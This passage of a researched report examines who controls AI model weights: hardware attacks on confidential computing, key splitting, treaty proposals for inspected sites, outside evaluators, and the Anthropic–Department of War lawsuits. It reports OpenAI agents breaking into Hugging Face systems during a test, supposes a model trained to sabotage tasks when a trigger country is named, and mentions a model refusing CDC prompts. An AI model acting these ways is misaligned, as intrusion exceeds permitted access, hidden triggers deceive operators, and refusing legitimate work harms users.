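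WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October 2025 the WireTap researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended their method to current servers (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Their equipment, much of it second-hand, also cost less than $1,000, while earlier research had estimated around $170,000 for such a setup. They think a computer hobbyist could build it. The attacker has to fit a device to the server's memory and take control of its operating system. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes once everything is ready.

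On Intel's chips, the researchers extracted the attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false attestation reports for any machine. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted secret keys from inside a protected virtual machine, although AMD had added a feature to prevent an earlier, software-based form of the attack. They bypassed Nvidia's attestation without breaking the GPU itself, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. A language-model application then passed the check while running with no protection.

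The team didn't claim to have stolen a commercial model's weights. But a key service that accepted such a false report would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and the attacker could then read the weights.

Chip makers introduced this weakness when they extended encryption to more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, far too little for a large model. The server version covers up to a terabyte. To reach that size, Intel gave up some of the earlier protections, so the same data stored at the same place in memory now always looks the same when encrypted, and an observer can learn from the repetitions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a real fix requires changing the processor's hardware, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't correct the problem with an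 update to existing chips.

Intel and AMD reply that they never promised protection against this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 as affected, but maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel recommends a setting on its newer processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which tamper with memory instead of only watching it. It also tells anyone relying on a machine to find out how well the owner physically protects it. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it also considers physical attacks out of scope.

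AMD's response to a reported flaw depends partly on whether the attack needs physical access. When researchers found a flaw that a hostile administrator could exploit through software, AMD issued or scheduled fixes, which are listed in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. It has occasionally fixed flaws outside its promise too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that is outside the promise because it needs physical access, yet AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. Customers can't count on such fixes, since AMD refused to provide them for the attack described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which KU Leuven and other universities reported.

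Nvidia's design for self-hosted models also doesn't cover physical attacks. So all three companies sell a product that keeps out the owner's software but leave it to somebody else to stop the owner from physically tampering with the machine.

### When the owner of the building is the one to keep out

In a large cloud data centre, that somebody is the cloud company. A thief would have to get past guards, open the right server and take over its operating system without anyone noticing, which *TEE Anchor* counts in favour of guarded data centres. The cloud company could carry out the attack itself, but it would risk a business worth far more than one model, and a technician acting alone would have to hide the work from colleagues.

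When a model runs on a customer's premises, the developer wants to protect the weights from the people who control the building. Those people already have the physical access and control of the operating system that the *TEE.fail* attack requires. They may also own the server, and they can work on it for weeks. The equipment for the attack costs less than a good laptop. Most hospitals and banks would never try it, but a competitor or an intelligence service might, and it could buy a server through a company that looked like an ordinary customer. Google's claim that confidential computing protects Gemini's weights in customers' buildings is therefore much stronger against a curious administrator than against a determined thief.

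Chuang and colleagues saw this mismatch in the systems they attacked. Many of these belonged to blockchain networks. Chip makers assume that the operator keeps the machine safe, but these networks used the protection because they didn't want to trust the operators. Anyone with a suitable server could join by presenting a valid attestation. In their earlier work on WireTap, the researchers had advised such networks to stop accepting arbitrary machines.

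A developer can at least limit the damage from a break-in elsewhere by having its key service accept only listed processors. If the service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can extract the attestation key from a server of their own and use it to impersonate an approved customer. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain systems are adopting lists of approved processors, or checks that the machine is in a secure data centre. Intel says platform owners can support this by identifying which chips' certificates are theirs.

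Such a list doesn't help when the thief is a customer on it. The hospital's processor is genuine, the developer approved it, and it is where the developer expects it to be. To protect the weights there, the developer would need a locked cage, cameras or inspections that the hospital's staff couldn't get around. The tamper-proof module that Gekker and colleagues list as a priority would be another option, but they describe it as something to design and build. RAND's security levels for weights rank defences by the strength of attacker they can stop, so stopping a curious technician would require a much lower level than stopping a foreign intelligence service.

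### Splitting the key

A single key service can refuse restarts unfairly, go bankrupt or employ someone who steals the key. The developer could reduce these dangers by dividing the key among several parties. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In a simple case, three parties each hold a share, and any two of them can recover the key together.

Suppose the secret key is the number 7. The developer picks another number at random, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. Each holder receives one point on the line:

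- at x = 1, y = 11
- at x = 2, y = 15
- at x = 3, y = 19

Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses x = 0 at 7. One holder alone has a single point, and a line through a single point could cross at any height. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share gives no clue at all.)

The three holders might be the developer, the hospital and an independent trustee. At each restart, the holders check the machine's attestation separately and send their shares directly into the protected virtual machine, which puts the key together. The developer can't block a restart that the hospital and the trustee both approve, and if it goes out of business, the hospital can keep the model running with the trustee's help. The hospital can't recover the key with its share alone. The "start switch" that Heim and colleagues suggested for risky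 training runs would divide control in much the same way.

The number of holders who must agree determines who has power. If all three must agree, any one of them can keep the model from restarting, and so can a failure of one holder's computer. If any two are enough, a careless trustee could help the hospital recover the whole key outside the protected machine. The trustee therefore has to check the attestation properly every time, and might be fooled by a forged report as easily as the developer would be.

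Splitting the key protects it only until the machine puts it back together. Chuang and colleagues showed the danger by attacking Secret, a blockchain network for confidential transactions that gave every participating machine the same master key. They extracted a private key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network. If customers have different secrets, giving each one a different encryption key would prevent this. It would help a model's developer much less, because every customer's key unlocks the same weights and a thief needs to succeed at only one site.

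### Hiding the weights with software alone

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a cheaper defence that needs no special hardware. It leaves the weights readable but makes them hard to reassemble. Serving software normally loads a model's layers in order and places each one in a continuous stretch of the GPU's memory, so someone who copies that memory from outside can work out where each part of the model begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters their pieces across the memory and moves them from time to time. It also sends meaningless traffic between the processor and GPU to slow down anyone copying data over that connection. The serving software keeps a map of the pieces, so the model's output doesn't change.

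The team tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a copy of the GPU's memory in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. Shuffling added up to three seconds to startup, and the team measured no slowdown afterwards. But a thief who has taken a copy home could work on it for much longer than eight hours, and someone may yet find a better method of sorting the pieces. For attacks on the connection between processor and GPU, the team simulated the eavesdropping device instead of building one.

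Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Their design, CloakLM, assumes that the developer controls the operating system and serving software, and that the attacker is outside them, perhaps on a neighbouring machine in a cloud. It could therefore help a developer that rents servers. It wouldn't protect a model from hospital staff who administer the server it runs on, because they could read the map of where its pieces are. Jain and colleagues recommend using CloakLM alongside confidential computing, which could hide the map from those administrators as long as the hardware protection held.

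## The case for keeping the most capable models at a few inspected sites

If hardware can't reliably keep weights from the people who control a building, governments could limit how many buildings hold the weights of the most capable models. Supporters want these models kept in a few known data centres, where public or international inspectors can check which models are running and how people use them. A hospital could still use such a model over a network but couldn't have its own copy.

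The idea comes mainly from researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the US and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. If the agreement forbade using a model to design weapons, inspectors would have to know about every running copy, because a single unknown copy could do the forbidden work. Each known copy would also need the agreed oversight, such as a filter on questions and answers.

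Scher and Thiergart conclude that the most promising way to account for every copy is to keep the weights at a small number of monitored locations. Security there would have to stop even the developer's own staff from taking a copy out. It would also have to be in place before the first leak.

### Inspection, joint custody and state ownership

Under the mildest version, private companies keep the weights but must let inspectors in. The inspectors might only report what they find, or they might also have the power to stop a model, which would give them some operational control. A government agency could stop a model without holding its weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, along with mandatory outside testing, The Decoder reports.

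Under joint international custody, several governments would hold the weights, and none could copy or run the model alone. They could split the decryption key so that restarting the model required shares from more than one country. Some proposals call for countries to develop advanced AI together, including a "Multinational AGI Consortium" and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. But a joint project isn't joint custody unless its members also agree on who holds the keys and who may take a copy home.

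With state ownership, one government would own the weights and control the site. It wouldn't need other countries' consent, but they would have to take its word for what the model was doing. The o3 installation at Los Alamos falls short of this, since OpenAI still has the original and there is no sign that it gave up its rights. A government could buy a developer's weights or try to take them by law. (The Defense Production Act, which US officials have threatened to use against Anthropic, gives the government powers over private suppliers, but using it needn't make the government the owner.)

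### How inspectors would look for copies

Inspectors would start with the chips, since a model can't run without them. Scher and Thiergart describe methods that could work together:

1. Each country declares its data centres and registers who owns the AI chips in them and where they are.
2. Inspectors visit, check a random sample of the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.
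4. Each data centre records what its chips do. Inspectors repeat some of that work in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the records are true.
5. Inspectors use attestation to confirm that the running model is the one they tested.
6. Inspectors interview staff, and governments protect people who report violations.

Visits, cameras and interviews need political agreement but little new technology. Chips that reliably report their own location would make many visits unnecessary, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought such chips were at least two years away. A year later, a team including Scher knew of no significant progress and expected another two to five years of work.

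These methods are better at finding chips than at finding weights. An inspector could count every chip in a building correctly and miss a portable drive with two terabytes of weights on it. The country under inspection might help smuggle the drive out. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments could spend billions of dollars on cheating. Inspectors would therefore have to control what leaves the building, in people's bags and over the network, as well as what runs inside it.

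Scher and Thiergart also consider ways to let the weights leave the inspected sites. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chips are secure enough, and the later attacks by Chuang and colleagues support that doubt. More speculatively, users could run most of a model on their own machines while a monitored data centre ran one essential layer. Every answer would then pass through the monitored site, unless users could reconstruct the missing layer. A third option is to restrict nearly all the world's AI chips so that they can't run the model without permission, which would be harder than guarding a few buildings.

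### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The treaty is mainly meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and only secondarily to govern custody of existing models. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

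The treaty limits training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the abandoned US rules. Developers of monitored runs would have to show inspectors all their training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve each run in writing before it began.

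Any group of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find these groups and bring them under inspection, and would then update their registers at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A technical body would run the inspections. The US and China would form the first Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions.

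The chips could stay in private hands. Large data centres would stay where they are, but the owner of a smaller group of chips might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. The treaty doesn't transfer ownership of weights either, but the technical body could ask for the finished model from any monitored run, along with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). An international body could therefore hold copies of new medium-sized models. The strongest existing models, which took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train, would stay with their owners. The plan therefore relies mostly on inspecting private sites, with limited joint custody of weights.

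It also leaves a gap for stolen weights, because a thief could run a capable model on a group of chips small enough to escape inspection. Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for the trillion-weight model from the earlier example at one byte per weight. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan concentrates on training, and they want countries to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe. If such a model already existed, they write, governments would also need more invasive controls on running it.

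### What outside evaluators received in 2026

Developers have begun to let outsiders in, though on their own terms. During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants "embedded evaluators" who work inside the developer with the same access as employees.

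The Hugging Face attack also shows that a model can do harm through a network connection even if its weights never leave the site. Inspectors would have to check which outside systems the model could reach, as well as whether anyone had copied the weights.

In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work on this basis. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. The same report lists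 the model's architecture as off limits, whereas CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says only that Anthropic may keep certain architectural details out of print.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers can't check the reasoning that relied on the redacted evidence.

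OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

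Critics said OpenAI's terms for its assessors weren't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could see the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are credible and their work valuable, but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge.

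Neither company appears to have given an evaluator custody of its weights. METR's work at OpenAI includes sampling from checkpoints of the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Sampling means asking a checkpoint questions and studying its answers, which doesn't require a copy of the weights. It isn't clear whether any evaluator's current access would let it read or copy them. There is also no sign that an evaluator holds a key or can stop a run, as the draft treaty's technical body could.

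The companies also choose who examines them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture, for its work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

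### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

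None of these commitments specifies where a company should keep its weights or lets anyone else hold a copy, and the accord doesn't require companies to admit government inspectors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accept that turning the steps into law may make sense later. For now, a company could comply fully while copying its weights to any number of data centres.

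### Objections and replies

Confining the most capable models to a few sites would give great power to whoever controlled those sites. Under the draft treaty, a French developer would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to train even a medium-sized model. Countries that didn't join would lose access to AI chips. European politicians who already object to depending on Washington would be unlikely to welcome needing China's approval too.

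Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also suggest sharing control among several countries, defining the powers narrowly and making their use transparent. The comparison favours the treaty if superintelligence is close. To someone who doubts that, the treaty would definitely concentrate power in order to prevent something that might not happen.

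A few large sites would be obvious targets for spies, saboteurs and missiles. Supporters can reply that a country can guard five buildings better than 500, and Scher and Thiergart expect the necessary security to be easier to achieve with fewer facilities. The draft treaty treats the vulnerability partly as an advantage, because other countries could more easily disable a concentrated group of chips if its owner broke the rules. That may deter cheating, but a hospital that relied on the same site could lose service in such an attack. Backup sites would help, though each would need to be inspected and would hold another copy of the weights to protect.

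People who want their own copy would lose most of its benefits. The server with eight B200 chips described earlier has 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, which puts it over the treaty's limit. A hospital that owned one would have to declare it and might have to move it to a larger facility. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because many companies already use distant chips through the cloud. But remote use would bring back the risks to privacy and continuity that a local copy avoids. The hospital could still run a smaller model on a server below the limit.

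Confinement comes too late for models whose weights anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and developers had openly released many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think governments could stop people from using these models. Their treaty's limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making the models much more capable.

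New models could cause the same problem if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After three years, a developer would need only about 3.7 × 10²² operations to match a model that once took 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would take two years to complete the original training run but only about 27 days to complete the smaller one, and nobody would be inspecting them. The draft treaty therefore also bans some AI research. Without such a ban, inspectors could keep one set of weights in its building, but others could eventually train an equally capable model elsewhere.

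## Does the supplier keep control after delivery?

In March 2026 the US Department of War ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude models for department work. One of its stated fears was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. The two lawsuits that followed made public a good deal about what a developer can do to a model that others are running. They also showed how much a developer decides in training, before delivery.

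### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for these models allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

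In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

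Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

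The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act even though it already had Claude Gov running on systems that Anthropic couldn't enter. Its staff could have given the model a surveillance task immediately. The California court describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. But the department would have been breaking the terms it used Claude under, and Anthropic had warned that, based on its own training and testing, Claude wasn't safe for either use. The department therefore still wanted the supplier's permission, and perhaps a model trained differently.

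### What Anthropic can do to a running copy

Most of the technical record comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. By their account, Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the department or to one of its main contractors. The department and outside cloud providers then test the model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but it does not run or supervise the tests.

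Once the model is in use, the executives said, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down, or see what the department's staff ask. Claude Gov includes a monitoring system that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the system can't block a request or change an answer. The commercial version of Claude has stronger safeguards, which work in real time to detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene.

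Anthropic also can't patch Claude Gov the way a software company patches a program. To change the model, it has to train a complete replacement, which then goes through the same tests and needs approval before anyone uses it. The department's cloud provider takes part in the testing, so Anthropic would need both the department and the provider to accept a new version.

The government challenged some of this at first. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo on which the department based its case. In it he warned that Anthropic might "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during "ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but in another declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling the court that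 Anthropic's real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

The table sets Anthropic's sworn account, as the California court reported it, beside the government's position by the time of the ruling in August.

| Could Anthropic... | Anthropic's sworn account | The government's position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| shut down or alter a running model? | No | Dropped the claim after making it in March |
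| see prompts or risk scores? | No | Offered no evidence against Anthropic's account |
| let the model get worse by feeding it new data? | No, a deployed model doesn't change | Raised this in the memo but offered no evidence |
| replace the model without approval? | No | Didn't contest that it decides when a new model goes in |
| hide harmful behaviour in a new model? | The existing tests are good enough to find it | Made this its main argument, but offered no evidence that the tests would fail |

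A running model reads its weights but doesn't change them, so the copy that answers users' questions in December has the same weights as the copy that the testers approved in June. Michael misunderstood this when he wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced". The model may become less useful as the world changes, but the supplier doesn't cause that remotely.

Anthropic used the government's retreat in its other case. MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says* reports that the company's final brief accused the department of having "abandoned" part of its argument. Michael's two declarations support that accusation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which reproduces the court's docket, the government also wrote to the D.C. Circuit on 12 May to update statements in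 its brief and in a declaration. The docket entry doesn't specify which statements.

No independent expert inspected the systems for the California case. Judge Rita Lin granted summary judgment, meaning she ruled without a trial because she saw no real dispute over the facts that mattered. Facts can be undisputed without being proven. But the government was best placed to prove Anthropic wrong, since the model was running on government and contractor systems. The government told the court about an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but never claimed that the audit had found any. It had a strong motive to report a hidden connection but reported none, which is good evidence that none existed.

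The finding applies only to Claude on national security systems. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, its commercial customers lost the model within hours. The same company can therefore shut off a model in some arrangements but not others.

### Behaviour fixed before delivery

During training, a developer decides which tasks a model will do, which it will refuse and how hard it will try. Those decisions are in the weights, so they go wherever the weights go, including onto a customer's own server or an air-gapped network. None of the four parts of custody covers this influence, because the developer exerts it before anyone else has a copy of the weights.

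A customer can undo some of the supplier's training if its staff can read the weights and have the right to change them. They can then train the model further and weaken its refusals. This is another advantage of openly published weights. The public record doesn't establish whether the department could do the same with Claude Gov. If it received a model that only Anthropic could modify, it would have had to accept Anthropic's choices for as long as it used that version.

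Open refusals are a nuisance, but they are the easier problem to deal with because a buyer can discover them by testing the model on the job before relying on it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The CDC was using the commercial model, which was more cautious than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even carelessness.

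Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. By the summer the government's main argument was that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral views. Suppose a developer trained a model to plan supply routes well unless the prompt named one particular country, and slightly badly when it did. A tester who never named that country would approve the model. An engineer couldn't spot the problem by reading the weights either, because models are still black boxes, meaning that nobody can yet look at their billions of numbers and list everything they will do.

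Lin gave several answers to the concern that a supplier could plant a fault in an update. The department tests each model on the tasks it plans to use it for, and it had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted fault. It also decides when a new model goes into service, so it could keep the old one. Many other suppliers of defence software could also try to plant a fault in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model.

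These answers were enough for the judge to decide whether Anthropic posed a special danger. They are less reassuring to a buyer who wants to know whether its tests would catch a well-hidden fault. The ruling shows that the government had no evidence of such a fault, but not how good the tests are.

A supplier can also decline to provide the next version. Anthropic couldn't stop a running copy of Claude Gov, but it could have refused to train a successor, and one of the world's best models can look dated within a year. This gives the supplier leverage over a customer's plans for next year, but not over an operation already under way. In practice, Anthropic offered to help the department move to another company's model if the two sides couldn't agree.

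### Two courts, two definitions

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, the law at issue, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She also found that the department hadn't properly considered less severe measures, even though it could have removed Claude through its ordinary buying rules. Hegseth's ban on companies dealing with Anthropic had no legal basis, as the government conceded.

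The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the definition includes the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He didn't think this required a bad motive. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes him as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

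On this reading, it hardly matters that Anthropic can't reach a running model. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

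That sentence and the California record, in which Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, seem to conflict mostly because they are about different times. Anthropic can't make a deployed copy obey the policy, but it could train a future version to refuse whatever the policy forbids. If the department accepted that version, the contract's restrictions would in effect be built into the weights.

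It remains unclear whether Anthropic ever trained Claude Gov to refuse either of the two disputed uses. The majority relied on restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The only example in the California record comes from the CDC and involved the commercial model. If the majority had that incident in mind, it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a weapons system.

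The majority also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The incident appears less serious in the California record, where an Anthropic executive had made a remark to a software supplier questioning how Claude had been used, and Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

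Michael's account of the contract talks gives a better reason for the department to be uneasy. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two restrictions. The California court treated this as an offer to loosen the policy, since the policy otherwise allowed no exceptions. An officer might reasonably see it as having to phone a supplier in the middle of a battle. Either way, Anthropic's control would have come from the contract, because the model would have answered whether or not anyone made the call, unless Anthropic had also trained it to refuse.

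Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and hadn't meant to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk quotes her as writing that, under the majority's decision, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

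Her objection is serious because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers the whole industry. But the law also required Hegseth to find that the risk was significant, that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. These conditions could protect a developer whose restrictions had nothing to do with defence, though they protect it less if judges largely let the Secretary weigh the risks, as the majority did.

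The courts also disagreed about the department's motives. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent on 4 March, just after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. The department's motive affects whether the government acted lawfully, but not what Anthropic could do to a running model. The reports of the D.C. ruling don't suggest that the majority thought Anthropic had remote access.

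The D.C. decision may not be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as The Vanguard USA reports. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. There was no sign of a decision by the end of November. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California ruling goes against the wider bans.

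### OpenAI's agreement with the same department

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the February 2026 agreement covered cloud use only and that it would run and update the safety systems itself.

If that description is accurate, OpenAI kept a kind of control that Anthropic didn't have. When an analyst at a military base asks Claude Gov for something close to a forbidden use, Anthropic doesn't see the question. The monitoring system records a score that Anthropic can't read, and the model answers or refuses based on training from months earlier. If Anthropic somehow heard about the question, it could complain, go to court or train the next version differently.

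With a safety system that OpenAI runs, the question might pass through a filter that OpenAI can adjust. If the company made the filter stricter, the analyst might start getting refusals even though the model's weights hadn't changed. Whether this could happen depends on details missing from OpenAI's short description. The safety system might only record requests, as Claude Gov's does, or the department might have to approve each change. It is also unclear whether the model would keep answering if someone disconnected the safety system.

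According to the California court, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He runs a competing company and had just lost the department's business when he wrote it, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. If he was right, OpenAI had less control than its description of the arrangement implies.

OpenAI's contractual limits also resemble Anthropic's. In a statement of principles published on 8 July and quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said that its contracts with the department allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two are close to the restrictions that Anthropic had refused to drop. The summary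 doesn't specify who decides whether a use breaks these limits. The department would find a contract much easier to accept if it, rather than the supplier, made that decision.

The department's choice of supplier is a poor guide to who had technical control. It excluded Anthropic, which couldn't intervene in a running model, and signed with a company that, by its own description, would operate part of the service. Hegseth had complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military decisions, which a company can seek through a contract without access to the machines.

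Whether the supplier can step in after delivery depends on who administers the system, both in a cloud and on a customer's own server. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both ran in a cloud. The department and its contractors administered the system for Claude Gov, and Anthropic stayed outside it, much as it does with Amazon's copy of Claude on Bedrock. OpenAI said it ran part of the system for its models.

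### What would settle the remaining doubts

The department and its suppliers could answer most of the open questions without revealing any secret task or publishing any weights. An auditor with security clearance could check these points and publish the results:

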